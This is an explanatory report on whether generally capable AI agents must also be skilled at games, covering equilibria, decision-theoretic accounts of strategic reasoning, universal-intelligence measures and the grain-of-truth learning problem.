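# Must capable general agents be good at games? Multi-agent competence and general problem-solving ability

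## What the question asks, and the game theory it needs

AI researchers disagree about whether an agent that solves hard problems in general must also be good at dealing with other agents. Suppose a system proves new theorems and designs experiments as well as a strong scientist. Must it also negotiate well, bluff when bluffing would help, and coordinate with a partner it has never met? Some think it must, or nearly so, because other agents are part of a complicated world, and whatever lets the system cope with the rest of that world will let it cope with them too. Others think that dealing with agents is a separate problem, and that an AI could be strong at science but weak at games.

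In this report, as in game theory, a game is any situation in which each agent's result depends on the other agents' choices as well as its own. Chess, a pay negotiation, an auction and two cars arriving at the same junction are all games. *Multi-agent competence* is the ability to get good results in games. *General problem-solving ability* is the ability to do well across many tasks in which no other agent's choices matter, such as mathematics, science and programming.

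People ask because the answer determines whether AI will get better at handling conflict and cooperation as it becomes more capable, or whether that will take separate work. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) take seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) could be capable enough to wage a costly conflict but not to avoid one. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that he regards strategic interaction as "to some extent orthogonal" to the other capabilities a developer would naturally train.

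### Games, policies and equilibria

A theorist describes a simple game by listing the players, the actions available to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much the player wants the outcome, whatever the player's goals are. A charity's payoff, for example, can be other people's welfare.

A game differs from an ordinary decision because the other players are choosing too. *Multiagent Framework*, a section of an AI textbook, makes this distinction using "nature", a special agent that has no preferences and acts, perhaps at random, but not strategically. A chemist running a reaction faces nature, but when the chemist haggles with a colleague over laboratory space, the colleague is also trying to work out what the chemist will do.

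A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent does after every possible history (game theorists usually call it a strategy). A policy for chess must contain a reply to every sequence of moves that could arise. Policies may also involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in five with a certain hand. In a game where everyone acts once and at the same time, there is no history to react to, so a policy is just a probability for each action.

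A *best response* is a policy that earns a player the highest average payoff when the other players' policies are fixed. Let U(a, b) be the player's average payoff when it follows policy a and the others follow policies b. Then a is a best response to b if U(a, b) ≥ U(a′, b) for every policy a′ available to the player. Several policies can tie for best.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. John Nash introduced the idea, and in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951) he proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one equilibrium if the agents may randomise. An equilibrium need not be good for any agent, and the definition doesn't specify how agents would reach one.

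The children's game of matching pennies is a small example of all of this. Two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails, then reveal their coins at the same time. Even keeps both coins if they match, and Odd keeps both if they differ. In the table, Even's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Odd plays heads | Odd plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even plays heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
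| **Even plays tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would do better by switching. If both play heads, for example, Odd would do better by switching to tails, but then Even would do better by switching to tails too. Any equilibrium must therefore involve chance.

To find it, let q be the probability that Odd plays heads. Even's average payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is more than one half, Even's only best response is to play heads every time. But Odd's only best response to that is to play tails every time, which makes q zero, a contradiction. If q is less than one half, the same argument applies with heads and tails swapped. So q must be one half. Even must also play each face with probability one half, because if Even favoured one face, Odd would always play the other, and q would not be one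 half. This pair of policies is an equilibrium because every policy averages zero against a 50/50 mix, so neither player can gain by switching.

When Odd mixes evenly, Even does equally well with heads, tails or any mix of the two, so Even's own payoff gives no reason to prefer the even mix. Heads and tails must tie because, as Nash showed, a player in equilibrium gives positive probability only to actions that are each best against what the others are doing. Even benefits from mixing evenly because it leaves Odd nothing to exploit.

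An equilibrium policy can also do worse against a weak opponent than a policy that exploits the opponent's mistakes. If Odd plays heads 70 per cent of the time, an Even player who notices can always play heads and earn an average of 0.4 of a penny per round, while one who sticks to the equilibrium averages nothing.

Matching pennies is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. At the opposite extreme are games of pure common interest, where whatever is better for one player is better for all. Games between these extremes are *mixed-motive games*, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two neighbouring shops both want a clean and inviting street, but they compete for the customers who walk down it.

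The middle is by far the largest region. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) considers the simplest games, with two players and two actions each. There are 144 distinct games of this kind if only the ranking of outcomes matters, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player nearly eliminates pure conflict, because some pair can usually cooperate, if only against the third. Machine learning research has leaned towards pure conflict. By the paper's rough keyword count, around 10 to 15 per cent of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) papers were to work on pure conflict, against 2 per cent in economics papers.

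The difference affects what counts as playing well. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, whatever the opponent does. If such a game has several equilibria, Nash's theory implies that they are interchangeable, so the players can choose their policies from different equilibria and the resulting pair is still an equilibrium.

Outside zero-sum games this convenience generally disappears. For example, two friends want to meet in town but cannot communicate, and one slightly prefers the café while the other slightly prefers the museum. Both going to the café is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the museum. But if each friend follows a policy from a different equilibrium, they don't meet. Theorists call the problem of which equilibrium the agents end up in *equilibrium selection*.

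### What multi-agent competence consists of

"Good at games" covers at least four abilities, and an agent might have some without the others.

One is *planning* given a forecast of what the others will do. If Even is told that Odd plays heads 70 per cent of the time, it only has to work out a best response. This takes one line of arithmetic in matching pennies and can take enormous computation in a long game, but in both cases the planner can treat the other player as a known part of the environment.

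Producing the forecast is a separate task. *Opponent modelling* means forming and using a prediction of what a particular other agent will do, based on its past behaviour, its apparent goals, or what it seems to believe. ("Opponent" is the traditional word, but the other agent may be a friend.) The forecaster may also have to consider that others are predicting its behaviour, since an Odd player who sees that Even has noticed the 70 per cent pattern will stop playing that way.

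Another problem is *settling on a joint outcome* when several are available. The friends face it, as do any two parties to a negotiation. Good forecasts help, but each friend's choice depends on a forecast of the other's, and either meeting place would confirm the forecasts that led to it. The parties can settle on an outcome through conventions, messages, binding promises or appeals to fairness.

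The fourth is *working in a team*, which can go wrong even when teammates want the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons. Teammates may have incompatible conventions, like drivers from countries that use different sides of the road. It can be hard to tell whose action caused a success or failure, which slows learning. And an agent may have to work immediately with partners it has never trained with, when there is no time to talk.

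Other writers divide the subject differently. Dafoe and colleagues group the abilities needed for cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Their "understanding" is close to opponent modelling, while communication and commitment are largely ways to settle on an outcome and stick to it. Institutions, such as legal systems and norms, belong partly to a whole population, so they are not simply one agent's skill. Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in this area, gives a longer list in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*. Her two dozen or so properties include the abilities to compute approximate equilibria, judge whether others deserve trust, and avoid exploitation, but several are not abilities.

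The list includes altruism and spite, for example, which are part of what an agent wants. In the foundation's research priorities, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities, or dispositions, as what it tends to do. A disposition to cooperate is in this sense a preference and not part of multi-agent competence. The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that always cooperates there, with anyone, may be admirable, but it is easy to exploit, and its record is no evidence of skill. Conversely, a spiteful agent that ruins a negotiation because it enjoys the other side's loss may have forecast and planned faultlessly. Competence therefore has to mean getting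 results that are good by the agent's own preferences, with those preferences held fixed.

The distinction is harder to draw in an experiment than in theory. An agent may cooperate because it values the other's welfare, because it has worked out that cooperation will benefit it over many rounds, or because it doesn't understand that it could do anything else. The frequency of cooperation alone therefore doesn't measure a system's skill or motives. Tilli worries particularly about the third case, since cooperation that comes from strategic incompetence could be mistaken for evidence of safety.

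### Three senses of "can come apart"

People who say that general ability and multi-agent competence are separable may be making different claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

The weakest claim is that multi-agent competence and general problem-solving ability are *separable in principle*, meaning that an agent could have one without the other. This is mostly a matter for mathematics and for careful description of hypothetical agents. A single coherent example establishes the claim. Refuting it would require a proof that any agent good enough at problems without other agents must also be good at games.

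The two abilities are *separable in measurement* if they vary independently across a population of agents. One can test this by giving many people, or many AI systems, both kinds of test and checking whether those who do well on one do well on the other. The answer is a matter of degree, and it depends on which agents are sampled and what the tests really measure. Tilli points out that cooperativeness is hard to distinguish from general reasoning in a complex cooperation scenario, so a high correlation may partly reflect two tests of the same thing. Voudouris (2026) makes the more basic objection that averaging benchmark scores does not measure a capability at all. Instead, a tester must first propose which features of a situation should affect success, then measure those features independently, and then map how success changes as they vary. For games, a tester might vary how predictable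 the other player is while keeping the amount of calculation the same.

The claim of most practical interest is that the abilities are *separable in training*, meaning that a developer can train one without the other. Scores from finished systems cannot settle this. Testing it requires training a system on mathematics alone, or on games alone, and comparing its results on the one it was not trained on before and after. The Cooperative AI Foundation treats a related question as open, calling in *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities* for work on how far developers can advance beneficial cooperative capabilities ahead of other capabilities.

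The three claims are only loosely connected. Training an agent that has one ability and lacks the other would show that such an agent is possible, but few other inferences between the claims hold. Two abilities could improve together across every AI system on the market because every company trains for both, even if an agent could have one without the other. Swimming and running may go together among triathletes for the same reason, though a person can practise one without the other. And an agent that is possible in principle might never result from any training method people use.

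General ability and game skill could separate in two ways. An AI could be strong at science but weak at games, or it could be good at a game without having general ability, like a chess program that can only play chess. Whether capable general agents must be good at games depends on whether the first case is possible, so examples of the second don't answer the question. The answer may also differ among the four abilities. For example, an agent could plan very well against a forecast it was given but be unable to form one itself.

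## The argument that a game is one more decision problem

Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose when it doesn't know how things will turn out. In 1982 the statistician Joseph Kadane and his colleague Patrick Larkey, and separately the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, argued that it covers games as well, and that games call for no extra kind of rationality. Their reasoning has three premises:

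1. An agent chooses rationally when it maximises expected utility, given its beliefs about whatever it does not know.
2. The other players' choices are among the things it does not know.
3. Forming beliefs about other players takes no special kind of rationality.

If all three hold, a game is a decision problem in which some of the uncertainty is about other agents. Anyone who thinks general ability brings multi-agent competence can then argue that an agent skilled at decisions must also be skilled at games.

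An agent calculates the expected utility of an action by multiplying its payoff in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adding the results. A farmer deciding whether to harvest today uses the probability of rain, and the Even player in matching pennies does the same calculation with the probability that Odd shows heads.

As Spohn (1982) describes the method in *How to Make Sense of Game Theory*, a player lists the others' possible actions among the possible states of the world, assigns them probabilities, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Often this is all a player does, because people routinely treat each other much as they treat traffic or the weather. Game theory proper begins when a player thinks of the others as decision makers with aims and beliefs. Spohn therefore regards game theory as a specialised branch of decision theory,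 about agents who apply decision theory to one another.

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, found that distinctions game theorists care about, such as those between two-player and many-player games or between zero-sum and other games, matter much less on this view. Whether the players meet once or repeatedly matters more, which makes sense if players use past moves to forecast the next one. Isaac Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, summarises their position as being that no standard of rationality dictates what a player should expect of the others, and that whether the others are rational is an empirical question. Play therefore need not end in a Nash equilibrium. If Even expects heads and plays heads, while Odd expects heads and plays tails, both have chosen rationally, although Even loses a penny.

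The philosopher Robert Stalnaker put the same view bluntly in 1996, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015). He wrote that the acts of other agents are like chance events and natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". On this view, other agents' preferences matter to a player only because they help predict what those agents will do.

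These writers were all discussing rationality rather than skill. An Even player who is wrongly certain that Odd will show heads loses every round while maximising expected utility. To get good results, a rational agent also needs reasonably accurate beliefs about the other players. The argument therefore covers how to plan well against a forecast, but not yet how accurate the forecast will be.

### Does expected utility run out in games?

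The philosopher Edward McClennen accepted the standard solution for zero-sum games but denied that expected utility could justify it. In matching pennies, for example, Even's payoff gives no reason to choose the 50–50 mix that game theory recommends. McClennen concluded that there are two kinds of rationality: *parametric* rationality, which takes the features of one's situation as given and suits a chemist studying a reaction, and *strategic* rationality, which is for dealing with other rational agents. If he is right, an agent could be excellent at one and poor at the other.

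Allan Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, replied that McClennen had drawn the distinction in the wrong place. Matching pennies is strange because a player's choice is evidence of what the opponent expects, which the choice cannot affect. Suppose Even settles on heads and believes that Odd is good at working out what a rational Even would do. Then Even has reason to think that Odd expected heads, and now prefers tails. Only playing heads and tails with equal probability avoids this regret, and that strategy is only as good as the alternatives.

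Even a problem with no opponent can have the same kind of solution as matching pennies. Gibbard imagines that smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, and that the gene also makes people reckless in exactly this situation, so carriers tend to smoke. Suppose that smoking gives pleasure worth 1, that it always causes cancer in carriers, that cancer is worth −10, and that a person's chance of carrying the gene equals the probability with which they choose to smoke. Someone certain to smoke is then certain to be a carrier and would be better off abstaining, while someone certain to abstain is not a carrier and could have smoked safely. The two options tie only when the probability of smoking is 10 per cent, since 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.

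Gibbard even suspects that the game is the easier of the two cases. Rationality may permit more than one choice in a game, so a player can know that an opponent is rational without knowing what the opponent will do. If Dick cannot tell whether Jane will show heads or tails, and thinks the two equally likely, his beliefs match the equilibrium even though Jane may not be randomising at all. On this reading, a mixed equilibrium describes what the players believe about each other, and ordinary expected utility is enough.

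An agent still has to apply expected utility carefully when someone is predicting it. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. A driver who trusts the other's foresight can accept that "if I am going to drive straight on, he expects me to". It does not follow that if the driver were to go straight on, the other would have foreseen it and swerved. If both drivers make that inference, they crash. Gibbard compares this to the case of a person who is slow but infallible at arithmetic. The person has won prizes of $58 and $67 and can collect them only by ticking the right total on a form. Whatever total they work out will be correct, but it would be silly to tick $130 instead of $125 because $130 is more money.

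This reply preserves the premise that expected utility is the right standard, but it doesn't show that all decisions require the same skill. A chemist's choice of reagent is rarely evidence about how the reagent behaves, whereas a negotiator's offer is very often evidence about what the other side has been expecting. An agent could have vast experience of the first kind of decision and almost none of the second. Some environments may even respond to the agent's decision procedure itself, as when another party can inspect an AI's program.

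### The player's own choice

A player who treats the others' choices as unknown separates what it predicts from what it decides. This separation is hard to maintain in a game because the others' choices depend on what they expect the player to do. A player who reconstructs their reasoning may therefore end up predicting its own choice.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues that an agent cannot use such a forecast while it is still deliberating. Suppose an agent prefers option *a* to option *b* and can choose either. If someone offers it a ticket that pays 1 if it chooses *a*, it should be willing to pay any price up to 1, because it can buy the ticket, choose *a* and collect. Decision theorists often assume that the price an agent would pay for a bet measures the probability it assigns to winning. On that assumption, the agent is certain that it will choose *a*.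 But then *b* was not an option it could choose, and there was nothing to deliberate about. Levi concludes that agents should not assign probabilities to the options they are choosing between.

Wlodek Rabinowicz objected in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that an agent's willingness to both buy the ticket and choose *a* does not show what the agent would pay for the ticket alone. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments for Levi's thesis and suggests several uses for beliefs about one's own choice. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) replies that Hájek missed the most plausible version of the thesis, so philosophers have not settled the matter.

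If Levi is right, the main problem is with game theorists' own reasoning. They often assume *common knowledge of rationality*, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each player then knows that it will choose rationally itself, which can rule out options it is supposed to be weighing. Robert Aumann's derivation of *correlated equilibrium*, a relative of Nash equilibrium in which the players' choices may be linked, also assumes that the players share probabilities for every combination of actions, including their own. Rabinowicz thinks game theory can mostly do without common knowledge. Each player need only believe that the *others* are rational, that they believe the same of everyone else, and so on, with no player taking a view about itself. He is less sure that Aumann's argument works without the shared probabilities.

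Kadane and Larkey need neither assumption, since their player requires beliefs only about the other players. Levi's thesis therefore does little harm to their argument and may even help it by weakening the rival theory.

A more practical difficulty is what the probabilities of other players' choices mean. An experimenter can find out how likely someone thinks rain is by offering a ticket that pays out if it rains, and the offer doesn't change the weather. *Assessing Strategic Risk* points out that offering such a ticket in a game changes the game. If Even may choose a ticket that pays when Odd shows heads, Odd has new incentives to consider. The paper therefore defines the probabilities using only the actions the player already has, and the resulting numbers need not be unique. This makes a player's beliefs about an opponent harder to measure, and perhaps less definite, than beliefs about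 the weather.

### Where beliefs about other players come from

Most of the disagreement concerns the premise that forming beliefs about other players requires no special rationality. The game theorist John Harsanyi rejected this premise in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), his reply to Kadane and Larkey. He objected that they discard the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be. A solution concept such as Nash equilibrium is an attempt to work out what that information implies.

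Knowing that another agent is rational is sometimes enough to predict what it will do. Suppose a shop owner wants to stay open late only if the shop across the road closes early, and knows that the rival loses money by opening late whatever anyone else does. The owner has never seen the rival's opening hours, but can infer that a rational rival will close early, and so decide to stay open late. An agent that predicted the rival only from its past behavior would have to wait for data to learn what it could have worked out.

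Harsanyi, however, went further. In work from the 1960s that Spohn quotes, he held that the payoffs alone determine the probabilities that rational players assign to each other's behaviour. Spohn thinks this is the basic mistake, and matching pennies supports him. Even, who knows that Odd is rational, can be certain that Odd will show heads. Odd would show heads if it expected Even to show tails. Even would show tails if it expected Odd to show tails. Odd would show tails if it expected Even to show heads, and Even would show heads if it expected Odd to show heads, which was the initial expectation. Each choice is rational given the expectation behind it, so this reasoning can repeat for ever without a mistake. Expecting tails, or assigning any probability in between, is just as defensible, so the players' rationality, however widely known, does not determine what they should expect from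 each other.

Spohn concludes that players must get such beliefs from experience, and he offers a model of how they might. Two players repeat a zero-sum game many times. Each estimates how often the other takes each action, without considering the other's aims or intelligence, and plays a best response to that estimate. The record of past rounds gradually outweighs any initial prejudice. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that when two players do this using the raw frequencies, the proportions of their actions approach an equilibrium. Spohn's slightly looser version gives the same result. In matching pennies, each player ends up showing heads half of the time, which is the policy game theorists recommend, even though both are ordinary learners with no concept of a game.

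But this learner can be exploited, because it randomises only when its estimates tie. Otherwise, Even copies whichever face Odd has shown more often, so anyone who worked out the rule could predict Even's coin and win nearly every round. Two such learners reach the equilibrium frequencies only because both are equally simple. Spohn notes that the model treats the opponent as an irregular die and hardly extends beyond two-player zero-sum games. He also notes that it was very much an open question whether learners who think about each other's beliefs would do as well. Such thinking also has limits, since two players of matching pennies cannot both predict each other exactly.

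Knowing that the other players are rational helps an agent predict their actions in some games but barely helps in others. When it doesn't help enough, the agent needs evidence about how such players actually behave. A system that had learned only from mathematics might reason as well as any negotiator and still lack that evidence. It would be ignorant rather than irrational, and perhaps it could catch up quickly by watching, but until then it would get worse results. Kadane, Larkey and Spohn can accept all this, because they claimed only that games need no special *rationality*.

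### Reward maximisation among other agents

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make a version of this argument for machine learning in *Reward is enough*. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language, social intelligence and the capacity to generalise, all serve to maximise reward, a numerical signal of how well a learning system is doing. They treat other agents as part of the environment, and argue that an agent that maximises reward among them will learn to understand and influence them because doing so increases its reward. On their view, a developer does not have to formulate a separate problem, with its own objective, for each ability.

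This replaces beliefs and expected utility with trial and error, but the agent still has a single objective, and other agents are still among the things it learns about. Reward drives an agent to acquire an ability only if the ability earns reward in the environment where the agent learns. An agent that earns reward by proving theorems in a world with no other agents gains nothing from learning to bluff. The hypothesis therefore predicts social intelligence in systems that train among other agents, but gives no reason to expect it in systems that don't. Someone could fully accept the hypothesis and still think that scientific skill and game skill can be trained separately.

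### A score summed over every environment

Perhaps the link between general ability and games could come from the definition of general ability. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. The environment may involve chance, but a computer must be able to compute its probabilities. The total reward available in any environment is at most 1. An agent π then has the score

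Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's average total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on some fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to capture Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nobody can compute K exactly, so a tester can only approximate the score.

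The sum includes games, because an opponent that runs on a computer can be treated as part of the environment, with its moves as observations. Legg and Hutter argue that IBM's chess machine Deep Blue would score very low, since it does well in one complicated environment and badly almost everywhere else. Including games in the sum does not by itself mean that an agent with a very high score must be good at chess, poker and negotiation.

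That inference fails because of the weights. Suppose an agent plays a game against an opponent who moves at random, and we replace that opponent with a capable one that takes 100 extra bits to describe. That is a modest allowance, about a dozen characters of text, even though K ignores running time and a player that searches every line of play may have quite a short program. The new environment's weight is smaller than the old one's by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

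Suppose an agent earns the maximum possible reward in every environment without a capable opponent, and nothing in the rest. For simplicity, assume that each environment with a capable opponent has its own counterpart that has a random opponent and is 100 bits shorter. The weights of all environments add up to at most 1, so those with capable opponents have a combined weight of at most 2^(−100). The agent therefore scores within about 10^(−30) of the maximum, even though it loses to every capable opponent. With a billion different kinds of capable opponent, each adding 100 bits, the shortfall would still be only about 10^(−21).

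The example is artificial, and the same arithmetic applies outside games. A chemistry laboratory also takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so an agent could score near the maximum and be hopeless at chemistry. A near-maximal score guarantees little beyond competence in simple environments. The size of the penalty also depends on the reference computer. Changing computers alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable machines, but a machine with a capable opponent built in could remove most of the 100 bits and greatly increase the game's weight. Even so, the score does not link science to games, because it places almost no constraint on competence at either.

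Even the agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construct called AIXI, can lose to a cunning opponent. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after answering yes and loses it after answering no, so an intelligent player soon answers yes every time. On the thirteenth note, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. Legg and Hutter use the example to argue that yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. But unlike nature, an opponent who knows that a player expects simple patterns has a motive to set one up and can break it when that helps them win.

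*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also objects to the weights, but on more general grounds. It supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### Weighting environments by the agents in them

Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues (2011) observe in *On more realistic environment distributions for defining, evaluating and developing intelligence* that, for most reference computers, Legg and Hutter's formula gives almost zero probability to meeting another agent. Using the formula to define intelligence is like designing a test for life on Mars. They propose different weights, which they call the Darwin-Wallace distribution after the two discoverers of natural selection.

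The construction of the Darwin-Wallace distribution starts with a simple shared environment and a population of agents, all drawn at random with the usual preference for short programs. The agents interact and collect rewards between −1 and +1. At each step an agent dies with probability δ(1 − R)/2 + ε, where R is its average reward so far and δ and ε are small constants, and a new agent takes its place. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, for example, an agent with an average reward of +1 dies with probability 0.01 per step, and one with an average of −1 dies with probability 0.11. The process also occasionally replaces the shared environment, so that agents survive by coping with each other rather than by adapting to one environment. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree *i* weights each combination of environment and agents by its probability after *i* steps.

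Capable agents are meant to become more common as *i* grows. How much more common depends on where the replacements come from, which the paper leaves open. If they always come from the original distribution, a capable agent that needs 100 extra bits remains extremely rare, because lasting eleven times as long cannot make up for a factor of 2^100. If they come from the evolving population, success compounds and capable agents can eventually dominate.

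Hernández-Orallo and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution is uncomputable and that it has endless versions, depending on the death rates, population size and number of steps chosen. As a practical substitute, they suggest a series of tests at successive levels. Candidates at each level are tested alongside agents that did well at the previous one, and the tester can make rewards scarce to encourage competition or shareable to encourage cooperation.

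A follow-up, *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), notes that the distribution implicitly defines a social kind of intelligence, the ability to perform well in many multi-agent environments with many kinds of agent. That may well be a better thing to measure than Legg and Hutter's score. But the choice of weights changes only which agents count as intelligent. A system that proves theorems brilliantly but loses every negotiation would score close to the top under one set of weights and much lower under another, even though its negotiating ability would be the same.

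## Agents that must predict each other

Spohn advised that a player who cannot deduce what the others will do should learn it from experience. People learn to predict how a stone falls in this way. A physicist can drop a stone a thousand times and compare the results with each candidate law of motion, and the stone falls the same way whatever the physicist expects.

Another player is harder to predict because what it does depends on what it expects the agent to do. When the agent acts on a forecast, the other player sees the action and may respond in a way that makes the next forecast wrong. The other player may also be as complicated as the agent, because it is making the same kind of forecast about the agent.

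### Learning from a list of hypotheses

Most of the theory concerns *Bayesian* agents. In a game, such an agent starts with a list of hypotheses about which policy the other player is following, and gives each one a *prior*, its probability before any data come in. After each observation, the agent raises the probability of the hypotheses that made the observation likely and lowers that of the rest. It then averages the hypotheses' forecasts, weighted by their current probabilities, and plays a best response to this mixture.

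This works well if the true hypothesis is on the list. An agent that gives it any positive prior will, with probability one, come to predict almost as well as if it had known the truth from the start. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) stress in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that this classic result does not require a stable environment, since a hypothesis can describe another agent that is also learning. The total error also has an upper bound proportional to the logarithm of 1/w, where w is the prior of the true hypothesis. The bound for a prior of one in a million is therefore only twice the bound for one in a thousand.

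A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the policies the other players actually follow. Including the right policy for another player is much harder than including the right law for a stone. A list of every computable law will contain the one the stone follows, but the other player is also choosing a best response to its own list of possible policies.

### Going round the circle

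Suppose that Even and Odd are playing matching pennies again and again. Both know the rules, but neither knows the other's policy.

1. Even lists policies that Odd might follow and gives each a positive prior.
2. Even works out a best response to the whole mixture. This policy must keep track of every hypothesis at once, so it is often more complicated than any policy on the list.
3. Odd has made a similar list of policies that Even might follow. Even's best response is not on it, so Odd is wrong from the start.
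4. Odd can add Even's policy to its list. But this changes Odd's mixture and therefore its best response, and Odd's new policy may be missing from Even's list.
5. Even can add that policy too, which changes Even's best response, and Odd's list is out of date again.

The players can escape only if their lists already contain the best responses to mixtures over those lists. The *grain-of-truth problem* is to find a large class of policies with this property.

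Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, use a simple class to show what goes wrong. Suppose each player believes that the other shows heads with some fixed probability every round, and initially regards all values of that probability as equally likely. After n rounds with h heads, the forecast probability of heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the players care only about the current round and choose heads whenever their forecast is exactly one half, the first five rounds go like this:

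| Round | Even's forecast that Odd shows heads | Even shows | Odd's forecast that Even shows heads | Odd shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | heads | 1/2 | heads |
| 2 | 2/3 | heads | 2/3 | tails |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads | 3/4 | tails |
| 4 | 2/5 | tails | 4/5 | tails |
| 5 | 1/3 | tails | 2/3 | tails |

In round 4, Odd thinks Even will show heads with 80 per cent probability, but Even is certain to show tails. Each player believes the other is a biased coin, but both follow a rule that determines which face to show by counting past moves. Neither player's list of possibilities includes this rule, so more data will not help. In the long run, heads would come up about half of the time, as in Spohn's model, but the players' forecasts for each round would still be wrong.

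Even could add the counting rule to its list and would then soon beat an Odd player who kept counting. But if Odd also added the rule to its list, neither player would still be following it, and both lists would again lack the rule the opponent was actually using.

### When learning leads to equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that rational players who have a grain of truth end up close to equilibrium play. In their setting, a fixed group of players repeats the same game forever. Each player sees all past actions, knows its own payoffs, holds separate beliefs about each opponent, and maximises its expected total payoff, with later rounds counting for less. The proof requires a slightly weaker condition than a grain of truth, namely that any event with positive probability under the players' actual policies also has positive probability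 under each player's beliefs.

In an *ε-Nash equilibrium*, no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. Kalai and Lehrer conclude that for every ε greater than zero, with probability one, there is a time after which the probabilities of future play are within ε of those in some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The players' forecasts of what will actually happen become accurate because their beliefs allow for the truth. Their beliefs about situations that never arise may stay false, so Kalai and Lehrer had to prove separately that such players still behave almost as they would in some ε-Nash equilibrium. The players need not know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

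Kalai and Lehrer gave an example in which the condition holds. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect for ever. That round may never come. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the possible rounds, its best response is to cooperate until the other's defection seems close enough and then defect for ever. The other player already considers that policy possible, so both players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. They end up either cooperating for ever or defecting for ever.

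This class is tiny, however. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that if we add tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response to the larger mixture falls outside the enlarged class. Kalai and Lehrer had shown what follows from a grain of truth, but for more than twenty years nobody had a large class of policies that provided one.

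### When rational players cannot learn

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, studied players who each play a best response to their beliefs about the other. He showed that in many repeated games, if those beliefs satisfy a diversity condition he calls neutrality, each player chooses a policy that the other was certain it would not choose.

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, restate Nachbar's results as a list of four properties that no class of policies can have together. The restatement covers repeated games with two features. No action is at least as good as every other whatever the opponent does, and a player who sees the opponent's action before choosing can secure more than one who must commit to an action first. Matching pennies has both. The four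 properties are:

- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- If the class contains a policy, it also contains simple variations on it, such as the same policy with heads and tails swapped.
- There is some ε greater than zero such that, for every randomising policy in the class, the class also has a deterministic policy that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than probability ε.
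- Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

The conflict is easiest to see with deterministic policies. Suppose Even follows one from the class. By the second property, Even's list must include an opponent that works out what this policy will do and always shows the other face. The policy loses every round against that opponent, so Even would want to abandon it after learning to predict the opponent. But then the policy was not a best response to Even's beliefs. The same argument applies to every deterministic policy in the class, so Even's best response must lie outside the class.

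Nachbar's result does not apply to every game. In a later reply, Norman shows that rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games, such as the one in which the friends choose between the café and the museum. A player in such a game has no reason to avoid being predictable.

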